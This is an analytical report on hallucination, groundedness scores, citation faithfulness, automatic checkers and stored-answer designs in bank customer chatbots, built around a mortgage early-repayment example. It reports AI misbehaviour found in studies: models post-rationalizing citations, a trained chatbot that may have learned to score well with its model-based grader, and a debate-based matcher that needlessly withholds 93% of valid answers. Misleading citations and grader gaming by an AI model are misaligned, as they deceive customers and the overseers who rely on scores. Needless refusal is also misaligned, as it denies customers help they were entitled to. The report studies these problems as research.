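For this reason a bank should also measure the share of answers that contain at least one unsupported claim, which can be much higher than the share of claims that are unsupported. When Das and colleagues tested GPT-5 with keyword search on the GDPR, only 1.5% of its claims lacked support, but 20.1% of its answers contained at least one such claim. A bank could therefore truthfully report a groundedness score of 98.5% for a chatbot that adds something unsupported to every fifth answer. The answers in the test were long, averaging about 18 claims each. If every claim had an independent 1.5% chance of being unsupported,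 24% of 18-claim answers would be expected to contain at least one unsupported claim (1 − 0.985¹⁸), which is close to the 20.1% observed.

Scores also depend on how answers are judged. Das and colleagues did a separate count of only the claims that contradicted the source, which should give a lower figure. But for the same system on the civil code, this count found 16.6% of answers affected instead of 8.3%. That could not happen if both counts used the same judgments, so small differences between such scores mean little.

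### Grounded answers that are false and true answers that are ungrounded

The score is based on comparing an answer with the passages the model received. Those passages may be out of date or incomplete, and an answer can be correct even if they don't support it.

| Answer | Passages the model had | Groundedness | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "10% is free and we charge 1% on the rest, so you would pay £1,800." | Last year's tariff | 3/3 = 100% | No |
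| "The charge for early repayment is 2%." | Current tariff | 1/1 = 100% | No, because it omits the free allowance |
| "You would pay £3,600." | None | 0/1 = 0% | Yes |
| "Repayment is free." | Current tariff | 0/1 = 0% | No |

The £1,800 answer scores 100%, but it probably breaches the US ban on deceptive acts, the UK Consumer Duty and the GDPR's accuracy rule. A bank that kept the answer and the old tariff on file might meet all its record-keeping duties, but those records would only help prove the mistake. "The charge for early repayment is 2%" also scores 100%, though it would probably breach the US and UK rules because of what it leaves out.

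The answer that gives only the figure £3,600 gets the worst possible score but meets every duty of accuracy. The bank may still be failing in its separate UK duty to test and monitor its communications.

Human staff often give correct but ungrounded answers. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) studied customer support for a referral scheme at T-Tech, part of a banking group, in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*. They checked 8,680 factual claims from staff replies against the documents and customer records available to the group's chatbot, and could fully verify only 74.8%. About half of the remaining claims concerned customer records that were missing or incomplete. A low share of verified claims can therefore mean either that answers are invented or that the bank's files have gaps. The team used the unverified claims to find gaps in its documents.

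A bank can learn more by calculating the score twice, once against the passages the model received and once against the tariff that applied to the customer that day. The £1,800 answer would score 100% against the passages, but its rate and total would fail against the tariff. This would show that the model had followed its source and the source was wrong.

### When the bank supplies an outdated document

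Models often follow a document that no longer applies. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which the official answer had changed. They took questions that a model answered correctly without documents and added a genuine but outdated document. In their main comparison, the old document overturned 30% of the correct answers from a Llama model and 37% of those from a Qwen model. When the models were told to follow the document, the shares rose to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers in a similar test.

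This complicates the advice to confine a chatbot to the text supplied. That instruction should reduce claims from the model's memory, such as the waiver for people moving house, but it also makes the chatbot more likely to answer from an old tariff. The study didn't cover banking, where the danger may be greater because a model is unlikely to have learned a particular bank's current charges and so has little information that would contradict the old tariff.

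Deleting last year's tariff is the simplest remedy, but the bank may still need it for customers whose contracts fixed their charges under the old terms. In that case, the old tariff must stay in the index with a clear statement of whom it covers and when it stopped applying to everyone else. Ahmed and colleagues found that dates alone made little difference. With an explicit statement of when the old guidance ceased to apply, the larger Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 test cases, and the larger Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Ranking newer documents higher helped less, lowering the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points, and depended on accurate dates.

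### How much retrieval lowers hallucination

Retrieval works well when the system finds the right document. In the same study, the models followed current documents in 97% to 100% of trials. It is harder to establish how often a whole system gives false answers, because few researchers have tested the same model on the same banking questions with and without documents.

Much of the early evidence came from legal research tools. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that commercial tools using RAG, some of which were advertised as free of hallucination, hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries in one test. General-purpose models did so at least 58% of the time in another. The figures come from separate studies, so the difference between them isn't a reliable measure of how much retrieval helps. In newer tests by Das and colleagues, the share of answers with an unsupported claim ranged from 8.3%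 for the best system on the civil code to 48.3% for the worst on the GDPR. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) adds that finding the right legal source is still difficult when the answer depends on exceptions or on which rule takes priority. Bank documents can pose a smaller version of this problem, for example when a mortgage tariff includes a free allowance.

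In finance, better search may not be enough to prevent hallucination. Stoianov and colleagues tested models on 500 questions that an older bot had referred to staff. With the same documents and search tools, a Qwen model not trained for the job hallucinated in 68.6% of its text answers, GPT-5.5 in 17.5%, and a Qwen model the team had trained for the job in 8.6%. For 207 questions that depended on the documents, the team then replaced the trained model's search results with exactly the right material. Its hallucination rate barely changed, from 8.3% to 8.2%, so nearly all the remaining errors must have arisen when the model wrote its answers.

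That collection had only 12 files, so a search had little to miss. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) simulated a bank with 698 documents and 97 customer service tasks, such as replacing a lost card. The best AI agent completed 25.5% of the tasks when it had to search and 39.7% when the researchers gave it the right documents. These figures measure completion of long tasks rather than hallucination, and the models date from around the start of 2026. They still suggest that searching matters more in a large collection, but that it isn't the only difficulty there. *FinGround* (2026) supports the second point, since adding a check on each claim cut hallucinations about company filings by 68% with retrieval held equal.

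Three live services have published rates, with very different results.

| Service | Reported rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|
| Korean financial chatbot (Cho and colleagues) | About 21.9% of responses | Hallucinations, including unjustified refusals |
| Ryt AI, a bank's assistant (*Banking Done Right* (2025)) | Under 1.5% of cases | Hallucinations found in production logs |
| T-Tech's referral assistant (Stoianov and colleagues) | 0.6% of answers | Factual claims without support in the documents or records |
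| The same assistant | 9.3% of reviewed interactions | At least one error of any kind in the advice |

The Korean figure is an estimate from a field test. Assessors flagged 960 of 2,265 responses as faulty in some way. Experts examined 434 of those and confirmed 224 as hallucinations. Of the 224, 73 contained fabricated details, 65 answered a question when the answer wasn't in the passages, and 22 had a wrong number.

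Ryt AI's rate is much lower, but the "cases" may include the payments it handles, which leave less room for invented facts. It hallucinated mainly when answering general questions for which the passages were insufficient. The bank tolerates rates of up to 2% for "benign" hallucinations in such answers and 0.5% in high-stakes tasks such as transfers. A question about an early repayment charge would presumably fall under the 2% limit, although a wrong answer could cost the customer thousands of pounds.

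T-Tech's error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. Hardly any answers contained an unsupported fact, but nearly one interaction in ten had some fault. The errors reviewers had found in earlier versions included leaving out when a bonus would be paid. The assistant made serious errors in 0.7% of 722 reviewed conversation segments. The older bot it replaced made errors in 25.9% of interactions.

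### FinRAG-12B

*FinRAG-12B* (Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues, May 2026) introduces a model built to answer bank customers' questions, such as what the penalty is for paying off a mortgage early. Six of the nine authors work at Backbase, which sells software to banks, and the other three did the work while at Kasisto, which makes banking chatbots, so the study is partly a vendor's account of its own product.

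The team started with Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, and trained it on 98,648 further examples:

- 43,581 from a public collection of questions with documents and cited answers
- 20,499 that paired common customer questions with banking web pages
- 17,795 from real banking conversations, with passages that didn't contain the answer, so that the right reply was "I don't know"
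- 16,773 artificial questions about US company filings

The paper gives the share of "I don't know" examples as 22%, but they make up 18% of the total. The 22% figure matches their ratio to all the other examples. For the questions about company filings, the team also mixed the useful passage with three to seven irrelevant ones and varied its position, to counter language models' tendency to overlook text in the middle of their input.

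The main test had 258 questions from three financial institutions. Each question came with five passages, one or two of which were relevant, so the test covered writing answers but not searching for passages. The team compared FinRAG-12B with the original Gemma model and with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which was already old by 2026.

| Measure | FinRAG-12B | GPT-4.1 | Original Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
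| Answer quality (1 to 10) | 6.21 | 5.72 | 5.70 |
| Citation quality (0 to 100) | 73.1 | 70.8 | 80.2 |
| F1 score (0 to 1) | 0.936 | 0.900 | 0.964 |
| Questions refused | 12.0% | 20.2% | 4.3% |

The F1 score combines the share of a model's answers that were correct with the share of answerable questions that it answered. FinRAG-12B beat GPT-4.1 on all three quality scores, but the original Gemma beat both models on citations and F1. Katerenchuk and colleagues attribute Gemma's high citation score to its citing many passages, whether or not they were relevant. If so, a model can raise its score by citing carelessly, and FinRAG-12B's 2.3-point lead over GPT-4.1 on citations is also weak evidence of better citing.

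To score citation quality, GPT-4.1, one of the models under comparison, rated each answer on five qualities, including clarity and how well it combined information. Only one of the five, faithfulness to the sources, resembles groundedness, so a score of 73.1 doesn't mean that the passages supported 73.1% of the claims.

The refusal rates are hard to interpret because the paper says only that "some" of the test questions had no answer in the passages. A 12% refusal rate could be too high or too low. When the team compared training methods, a version trained in the same two stages refused some questions, and only 56% of those refusals were correct.

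More than 40 institutions use the system, but the live data come from only one, a large US credit union. The team sampled 3,297 customer queries from May to December 2025. An older model answered some and FinRAG-12B answered the rest, using the same documents and search system. FinRAG-12B resolved 84.5% of its queries without passing the customer to a person, compared with 77.4% for the older model. Satisfaction was 62.9% with FinRAG-12B and 59.5% with the older model, a difference that could be due to chance.

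The team reported no error rate for live answers. If a customer received the outdated £1,800 figure, believed it and closed the chat, the query could count as resolved. The live results show that the model reduced the work passed to staff, but not that its answers were true.

### The Hong Kong sandbox

The HKMA's report on the first round of its sandbox covers 15 projects from ten banks. They included customer chatbots and tools for loan approval, fraud investigation and suspicious transaction reporting.

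The banks tried several measures against hallucination besides low temperatures and placeholders. One bank instructed its website chatbot to consult the bank's data before every answer, recognise questions outside its scope and check that its reply was grounded. Another bank had its model begin each reply with the title of the source document and gave users a button that opened the exact paragraph. Other techniques in the report include asking the model to list the sentences that support its answer and combining RAG with further training on banking material. The banks generally found that instructions alone didn't produce consistently good answers. RAG helped but slowed replies.

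The report is good evidence that banks can build these controls, but it offers little evidence of how many false answers the controls prevent. It recommends hallucination rate as a measure for chatbots but gives no such rate for any bank. Its main results are about time saved and users' opinions. For example, users rated 86% of outputs favourably. The HKMA also chose the projects from more than 40 proposals, partly for their innovation, so they may not be typical of the industry.

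The report also overstates what a source reference can prove. In its example, a chatbot answers a question about a fixed deposit and cites the section, paragraph and version of the terms. The report says customers and staff could then confirm that the answer "was not a hallucination". But a chatbot can cite an outdated document, such as last year's tariff, just as precisely. The version label is the most useful part of the reference because a reader who knows the current version can see that the source is old.

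The HKMA (2025) has also unveiled a pilot chatbot that draws on a fixed body of material to answer questions about the sandbox's lessons. The HKMA announced in October 2025 that the sandbox's second round has 27 projects from 20 banks. The sandbox's successor, Sandbox++, extends the trials to pension providers, and the Hong Kong government expected technical work to begin before the end of 2026. Publishing the share of wrong answers with and without each measure would make these trials more useful to other banks.

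## Citations and automatic fact checks

A model can have the right tariff and still write something that the tariff doesn't support. A bank can have its chatbot cite sources so that readers can compare each claim with the cited passage, or it can have software make the comparison. Citations help only if they are right and somebody reads them, and the software also makes mistakes.

### Citation precision and recall

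Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures of how well an answer cites its sources:

citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

citation recall = statements that their citations fully support / all factual statements

Suppose the mortgage customer's chatbot has the current tariff and gives this reply:

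| Statement | Citation | Does the citation support it? |
|---|---|---|
| "You can repay 10% of the balance free." | Tariff, paragraph on the allowance | Yes |
| "We charge 2% on the rest." | Tariff, paragraph on charges | Yes |
| "That comes to £3,600." | None | – |
| "We waive the charge if you are moving house." | Tariff, paragraph on charges | No |

Two of the three citations support their statements, so precision is 67%. Two of the four statements have full support, so recall is 50%. The £3,600 figure the customer asked for follows from the tariff and their balance, but it counts against recall because it has no citation.

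Either measure can mislead on its own. A chatbot that cites one source correctly and leaves everything else uncited has a precision of 100%. Liu and colleagues note that a system could get high recall by citing every page on the internet after each sentence, but its precision would be very low. Neither measure depends on the length of the cited document, so a link to a 40-page tariff may fully support a sentence and still leave the customer searching for the right line.

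Citation recall counts only support from the cited passages, whereas the groundedness score counts support from everything the model received. But an answer of £1,800 that correctly cited last year's tariff for every step would score 100% on groundedness and on both citation measures.

### Whether the model used the source it cites

A citation can support a claim even if the model never relied on the cited passage. The model may have learned the 2% rate in training, written it from memory and then cited the tariff because it contained the same figure. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. In their terms, a citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped cause the model to write it.

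A customer checking the £3,600 needs only a correct citation, because the tariff confirms the figure wherever the model got it. Bank staff investigating an error need faithful citations to find which document to fix. Faithfulness also matters when the tariff changes. If the bank raised its rate from 2% to 3%, a model that had been writing 2% from memory might keep doing so while citing the new tariff. Staff could not have foreseen this from the earlier citations, which were all correct.

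Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested for unfaithful citations by altering the passages a model could cite. They asked a small model a question, gave it five passages, and told it to end every sentence with one citation. They then copied four words from one of its sentences into a passage that sentence hadn't cited, and asked the question again. In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in a Batman film, and cited an article about him. After the researchers added four words to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary.

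The citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Three versions of the model with further training that rewarded correct answers did no better. The researchers acknowledge another possible explanation, which is that the copied words were in the altered passage and the model was simply following its instruction to answer from the passages. The models tested also had only 7 billion parameters, and a bank may use a much larger one.

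Using a similar test on a larger model, Wallat and colleagues had found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. But they did not subtract the citations the model would have made anyway, and Khan and Bhuyan show how much this can matter. In one version of their test, the model cited the altered passage in 79% to 90% of cases, but it had cited the same passage in every case before the change, so the high rate is less alarming than it looks.

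Successive versions of a bank's tariff share most of their wording, so a model that matches citations by wording could easily cite the wrong version. The bank's log of the passages it gave the model is better evidence of which version the model had.

### How often citations support their claims

Recent studies have mostly tested tools that search the web, not bank chatbots. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports and then checked their citations. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right subject, but the page supported the claim it was cited for in only 39% to 77% of cases. A reader who saw a relevant page could easily assume that the claim was sound.

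More searching made the citations worse. Raising the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150 lowered the share of supported facts from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. A bank chatbot that answers from a few passages avoids much of this problem.

Other studies give quite different figures. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that 40% to 80% of citations were accurate across several AI search and research tools. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an earlier test in which the range was 78% to 94%.

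Part of the variation comes from the studies' methods. Liu and colleagues had people judge whether each source supported its statement, but most later studies use a language model because it is cheaper. In *DeepTRACE*, the model's judgments correlated with those of human assessors at only 0.62. Onweller and colleagues applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so they may have checked some sentences against sources that were never meant to support them.

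A claim's support may also come from somewhere other than the citation that follows it. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), the citation directly after a claim was the most common source of support, but it accounted for only 30% to 46% of claims. Other claims rested on sources cited elsewhere in the answer, search results that the answer didn't cite, or the model's memory. A bank that stores every passage supplied to the model can find support that the citations don't show.

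### Whether readers open citations

The available evidence suggests that few people open the sources an AI answer cites. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a Google search produced an AI summary, users clicked on a source in the summary in 1% of visits.

People don't click on citations much more when they have a reason to check them. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students used ChatGPT's references most, but hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. They were still mostly satisfied with the answers.

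A citation can make a bad answer more persuasive. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations increased trust even when the researchers had chosen them at random, and people who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

None of these studies involved bank customers, who have more at stake with a £3,600 charge than the students had with a question about why leaves change colour. Even so, a bank shouldn't rely on customers to find errors by following links. It could display the relevant sentence of the tariff under the figure, so that customers can compare the two without clicking. Citations are also useful to staff and ombudsmen, who check sources as part of their job.

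### How automatic checkers work

One kind of checker tests an answer claim by claim:

1. It splits the answer into separate factual claims.
2. It finds the passage most relevant to each claim.
3. A model trained to compare texts decides whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
4. Depending on the results, the software sends the answer, rewrites the faulty claims or holds the answer back.

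Calculated figures are a weak point for automatic checks, because a model that compares texts may not do the arithmetic. *FinGround* handles them separately. It chooses the likely formula from a library of 47, finds the inputs in the source tables and recalculates the figure. It accepts a difference of up to 0.5%, which would be £18 on a charge of £3,600.

A checker's precision is the share of flagged claims that are wrong, and its recall is the share of wrong claims that it flags. The F1 score combines the two. On 1,200 answers about company finances, *FinGround* had an F1 score of 91.4%, against 76.7% for FActScore, an older checker that treats all claims alike. But *FinGround*'s recall fell to 71.4% for wrong figures within 5% of the true value, so it was weakest on the errors that readers would also find hardest to notice.

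Testing claims separately also misses omissions, so "The charge for early repayment is 2%" would pass.

A simpler method is to give a second language model the question, the passages and the whole answer, and ask whether the passages support the answer. This model can also check for omissions if instructed to. But it may judge the same false statements plausible as the model that wrote them. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, tested a model used this way on answers about US company filings. It missed 5.3% of one type of hallucination and 46.8% of another, and it was worse at catching answers that were far from the truth than answers with small changes.

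Chen and colleagues then improved the judge's instructions, and the judge's accuracy in telling hallucinations from sound answers rose from 80.2% to 95.6%. But the new instructions also gave the judge the correct answer. A bank checking a live reply wouldn't have a correct answer to compare it with.

Language models used as judges also often miss citations to the wrong part of the right document. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested language models on legal citations. They reliably caught the easiest errors, but when a citation pointed to the wrong passage of the right case, they caught only 36.5% to 60.6% in one set of documents, and newer or larger models weren't always better. A bank chatbot would make the equivalent error by citing the right tariff but the wrong paragraph.

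Checking by repetition compares several answers to the same question, as semantic entropy does. It needs no document, but it misses errors that the model repeats in every answer. SelfCheckGPT, another such checker, had an F1 score of 72.8% in the *FinGround* tests.

The last method is to translate the bank's policy into formal rules. For the mortgage tariff, the main rule would be:

charge = 2% × (balance − 10% of balance)

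A language model extracts the balance and the charge from the chatbot's reply, and an ordinary program tests them against the rule. With a balance of £200,000, only a charge of £3,600 passes. The program gives the same result every time, so errors come from translating the rule or extracting the figures. If staff forgot to update the rate from last year's 1%, the check would approve £1,800 and block £3,600. The method suits charges better than terms such as "exceptional circumstances", which no formula captures. *FinGround* uses formulas in a limited version of this approach, and they achieved an F1 score of 90.2% on calculated figures.

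The table shows what each method would probably do with four mortgage answers.

| Answer | Claim by claim | Second model | Repetition | Rules based on the current tariff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1,800, with last year's tariff supplied | Pass | Pass | Pass | Flag |
| £1,800 from memory, with the current tariff supplied | Flag | Flag | Pass | Flag |
| "The charge for early repayment is 2%" | Pass | Could go either way | Pass | Pass, unless a rule requires the allowance |
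| £3,600, with no document supplied | Flag | Flag | Could go either way | Pass |

The first row shows the most serious failure. The first two methods compare £1,800 with the old tariff, which it matches, and asking the model again produces the same figure because it gets the same document. The rules catch the error only because somebody updated them separately. Every checker that uses a source treats that source as true, so a better checker can't correct errors that come from an outdated document.

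### Tests on customer service conversations

Two studies tested checkers on conversations, which resemble a bank chatbot's work much more than company filings do. *HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) studied chatbots that advise Indian consumers on complaints about banks, telephone companies and other businesses. Legal experts held 115 conversations with a basic chatbot, which produced about four hallucinations per conversation.

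HalluDetect uses a second model to judge the chatbot's answers, with some extra steps. It retrieves twice as many documents as the chatbot used, summarises the earlier conversation and lists suspicious statements. It then scores each statement from 1 to 5 for severity and drops those below 4, to avoid flagging polite phrases such as "feel free to ask". The researchers compared it with two existing checkers.

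| Checker | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect | 30.6% | 96.9% | 46.5% |
| HHEM 2.1 | 27.9% | 98.4% | 43.5% |
| HalluDetect, using Llama 3.1 | 54.6% | 80.6% | 65.1% |
| HalluDetect, using GPT-4o mini | 54.3% | 94.3% | 68.9% |

HalluDetect raised far fewer false alarms, but nearly half of its flags were still wrong. The comparison may favour it, because the annotators used HalluDetect to help them find the hallucinations. For example, it wrongly flagged an email address that the user had supplied earlier in the conversation, and it missed an invented street address for an Air India office.

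Anaokar and colleagues also used HalluDetect to compare five chatbot designs in simulated conversations. The basic chatbot produced 0.82 hallucinations per reply. Telling it to stay within its documents lowered the rate only to 0.77, but adding a second model to edit each reply lowered it to 0.45. A design that split the work among several specialised models did best, at 0.42, though 47% of its conversations still contained a hallucination. These rates depend on HalluDetect, which makes many mistakes.

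The researchers describe HalluDetect as suitable for real-time use, but they estimate that it takes about 23 minutes to check a conversation, or roughly three minutes per reply. On the hardware used for that estimate, it would suit a bank that reviews conversations afterwards, but not one that wants to stop a wrong answer before it reaches the customer.

The other study comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. In *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue*, Gao, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a test called OlaBench from the company's customer service records. It has 3,000 conversations to test general service, 1,000 for business risks such as promising too much, and 1,000 for hallucination. In the hallucination set, 481 cases involve false facts and 321 involve misuse of retrieved documents. The rest are irrelevant or illogical replies.

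| Model | Overall score (0 to 100) | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 70.6 | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.8 | 20.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.9 | 34.7% |
| ByteDance's base model | 67.0 | 23.7% |
| OlaMind, the same model after special training | 83.6 | 19.7% |

OlaMind had by far the best overall score, but GPT-5.2 hallucinated less. An earlier version of OlaMind, trained for good service without a penalty for hallucination, had the highest score for dialogue quality and a hallucination rate of 38.1%. A bank that chose a chatbot for its dialogue quality could end up with one that hallucinates more.

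The test cases came from past conversations with suspected problems, so they are harder than usual, and the hallucination rates don't estimate how often these models mislead ordinary customers. In live use, staff found in daily checks that OlaMind's rate was below 10%.

Small differences in the table also mean little, because a model marked the answers and agreed with human experts only 82.6% of the time. If its errors were spread evenly, it would give a chatbot that never hallucinated a hallucination rate of about 17%. ByteDance also used this kind of marking to train OlaMind, so OlaMind may have learned to get good marks as well as to answer truthfully. Gao and colleagues argue that checking the marking model against human judgments guards against this.

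### The HALO proposal

Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, propose combining several safeguards in a system called HALO. They work for FlowX.AI, a company that sells AI software to businesses. Their argument is that no model can be free of hallucination, but that a system around the model can stop hallucinations from reaching the user unnoticed. HALO has six layers:

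1. The model answers from approved documents.
2. Fixed workflows limit what it can do.
3. Several checkers examine each answer.
4. The system declines to answer when the support is too weak.
5. A log records every step.
6. Continuous monitoring looks for a decline in quality.

The design is sensible, and its most distinctive part is a check that uses no language model. When the system extracts a figure from a document, software looks for the same figure in the source, preferably beside a label such as "Total due", and tests whether related figures add up. This would catch the error if a model swapped two digits in an invoice. It would be less useful for the mortgage question, because the software would have to calculate the £3,600.

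The paper's example of an insurer whose hallucination rate falls from 28% to 8% uses an invented company and invented figures. The paper's evidence covers only part of the third layer and a simulation of the fourth. The researchers tested a simplified version of the matching software on 2,700 responses from RAGTruth, a public collection in which people have marked the hallucinations. They scored each checker by how often it ranked a hallucinated response as more suspicious than a sound one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The matching software scored 0.64 overall and 0.57 on question answering, the task closest to a bank chatbot's. A language model acting as judge scored about 0.85, and averaging the two checkers' scores worked slightly worse than using the judge alone.

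In a simulation where the system also declined to answer, withholding the half of the responses with the weakest support raised the share of sound responses among the rest from 65% to 76%. A bank with those results would refuse to answer half its customers and give about a quarter of the others an answer that was partly unsupported.

Răduță and colleagues report these results openly and say that they have not tested all six layers together, so "zero hallucination" is their aim rather than a demonstrated result. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), written with banks such as Canada's CIBC in mind, also concludes that such measures can reduce hallucination but not eliminate it.

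Several layers of checks are useful only if they make different mistakes. If two checkers each miss 10% of wrong answers and their misses are unrelated, only 1% get past both. If both compare the answer with the same outdated tariff, the second will miss the same errors as the first.

### What a checker does with a million answers

A checker that catches most wrong answers can still flag more correct answers than wrong ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot gives a million answers a month and 2% are wrong. A checker that catches 90% of the wrong answers and flags 5% of the correct ones would flag 18,000 wrong answers and 49,000 correct ones.

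| | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to the customer | 2,000 | 931,000 | 933,000 |
| Held back | 18,000 | 49,000 | 67,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 18,000 of the 67,000 answers held back are wrong, or about 27%. Correct answers are so much more common that the 5% of them held back outnumber the 90% of wrong answers held back. The checker is still useful because it lowers the share of wrong answers among those sent from 2% to about 0.2%. But the bank must handle more than 2,000 held answers a day, most of them correct, for example by having staff review them.

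A flag is even less likely to be right when the chatbot makes fewer mistakes. If only 0.2% of answers were wrong, the same checker would hold back 1,800 wrong answers and 49,900 correct ones, so about 3% of its flags would be right. HalluDetect's precision of 54% came from conversations with about four hallucinations each, and its precision would probably be much lower at a bank whose chatbot rarely made mistakes.

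If the bank adds a second checker with the same error rates, it must choose whether to hold back an answer when both checkers flag it or when either one does. Requiring both flags holds back 2,450 correct answers and lets 3,800 wrong ones through. Requiring one flag holds back 95,550 correct answers and lets 200 wrong ones through. Both results assume that the checkers' mistakes are unrelated.

Suppose that 5,000 of the 20,000 wrong answers came from an outdated tariff that both checkers rely on. Even if one flag is enough to stop an answer, 5,150 wrong answers would reach customers instead of 200. Adding more checkers that rely on the same tariff could not catch those 5,000 errors, but replacing the tariff could prevent them all.

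## Pre-approved answers and refusals

The strictest technical measure is the stored-answer design, in which the model can only pick a reply that staff have approved or refuse when none fits. The bank then has no generated text to check, and customers can't receive an invented sentence, though they may still get the wrong reply or a needless refusal.

### How RAL2M chooses an answer

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *RAL2M*, designed a system of this kind for fields such as finance and healthcare. It works in four steps:

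1. A search by meaning finds the stored question closest to the customer's, along with its approved answer and a supporting passage.
2. Five small language models each vote yes or no on whether the stored answer fully resolves the customer's question.
3. Another model combines the votes. It has learned from labelled examples which of the five tend to be right about which kinds of question, and which tend to make the same mistakes.
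4. If the estimated probability of a match is above 50%, the customer gets the stored answer word for word. Otherwise the system sends a fallback reply such as "I don't know".

The third step matters when the better judges are outnumbered. If two models that are weak on a topic vote yes and one that is strong on it votes no, a majority vote would send the answer, but RAL2M could still refuse.

Hong and colleagues write that this design eliminates hallucination in generation, which is true because the model generates nothing that the customer sees. The remaining error is accepting a stored answer that doesn't match the question, which they call "judgment hallucination". They add that such a mismatch "does not produce factually wrong information", since every stored answer is true.

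That is little comfort to the mortgage customer who asks what it would cost to repay the whole £200,000 loan. The bank's store might contain these three answers, all of them true:

| Stored question | Approved answer | What the mortgage customer would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "Can I repay my tracker mortgage early?" | "Yes, and there is no charge." | Repayment is free |
| "Can I overpay my fixed-rate mortgage?" | "Yes, you can repay 10% of your balance free." | Unclear, perhaps that repayment is free |
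| "What does it cost to repay a fixed-rate mortgage in full?" | "2% of your balance, after taking off the free 10%." | £3,600 |

A customer who receives the first answer is £3,600 short on the day of repayment, just as if a model had generated the word "nothing" in error. The answer would probably break the same rules on misleading customers. A claim-by-claim checker might also pass it, because the bank's documents on tracker mortgages support it.

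Even the third answer leaves the customer to do the arithmetic. The bank could use a placeholder for the amount, but somebody would still have to update the sentence and the calculator when the tariff changed.

### How well RAL2M works

To test the system, Hong and colleagues took 10,020 questions and answers from five public collections, on subjects such as Covid-19 and general knowledge, and generated 82,606 customer-style queries. Half had the same meaning as a stored question, and half were on the same topic but asked for something else. For example, one stored answer gave the average salary of a dancer, and a mismatched query asked what a typical professional dancer earns. Five people checked the queries. The researchers used 70% of the data for training and 30% for testing.

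The table shows some of the results. The last column follows from the precision and F1 scores in the paper.

| Method | Accuracy | Mismatched answers accepted | Matching answers sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector similarity of at least 0.85 | 53.1% | 38.3% | 42% |
| GPT-5 alone | 55.7% | 61.3% | 78% |
| Debate between models | 59.7% | 1.1% | 7% |
| Majority vote of five small models | 60.2% | 49.2% | 73% |
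| RAL2M | 70.7% | 13.9% | 56% |

In the debate, one model wrote a reason for and a reason against each match, and another made the decision. This method almost never accepted a mismatch, but it also withheld 93% of the matching answers. It was still more accurate than GPT-5 because refusing was right in about 57% of the test cases, a share implied by most of these figures. A program that refused every question would therefore also have been more accurate than GPT-5, at about 57%.

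RAL2M had the best balance, but 27% of the answers it sent didn't match the question. That is far too high for a bank, although the test was deliberately difficult and some of its labels are debatable. For example, many people would accept the average dancer's salary as an answer about a typical professional dancer. The system also needs a lot of training data. It accepted 47.8% of mismatches when trained on a tenth of the training queries, and 21.4% when trained on nine-tenths. The main results report 13.9%, which may therefore be somewhat too low.

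A second test, closer to banking, used 2,000 realistic customer queries and more than 50,000 Chinese questions and answers about insurance and financial services that 14 financial experts had verified. RAL2M made the right decision 95% of the time, compared with 83% for vector similarity and 80% for a majority vote. Hong and colleagues attribute the higher scores partly to easier queries, some of which were only loosely related to the stored question. They don't report the share of mismatches accepted, which a bank would most need to know.

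### The FCA's test of a chatbot with fixed answers

Approved text can also fail to help customers even when it is accurate and on the right subject. In *Money Talks*, an FCA research note, Ahmed, Almond and colleagues (2025) tested this with 9,305 UK adults. Each participant played a saver who already had emergency savings, could put away £200 a month for a year and wanted the best interest rate. They had to choose between an easy access account, a fixed-term account, a cash ISA (a tax-free savings account) and a regular saver, which was the right choice.

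The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three groups. The first read a web page of questions and answers written by people. The second had the same page plus a chatbot, and the third had only the chatbot. A language model had written the chatbot's text in advance, and the researchers had reviewed it for accuracy and relevance. Participants could only choose from three fixed follow-up questions, not type their own.

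| | Web page | Web page and chatbot | Chatbot only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right account | 49% | 48% | 37% |
| Understood the account information | 85% | 85% | 83% |
| Opened the chatbot | – | 58% | 74% |

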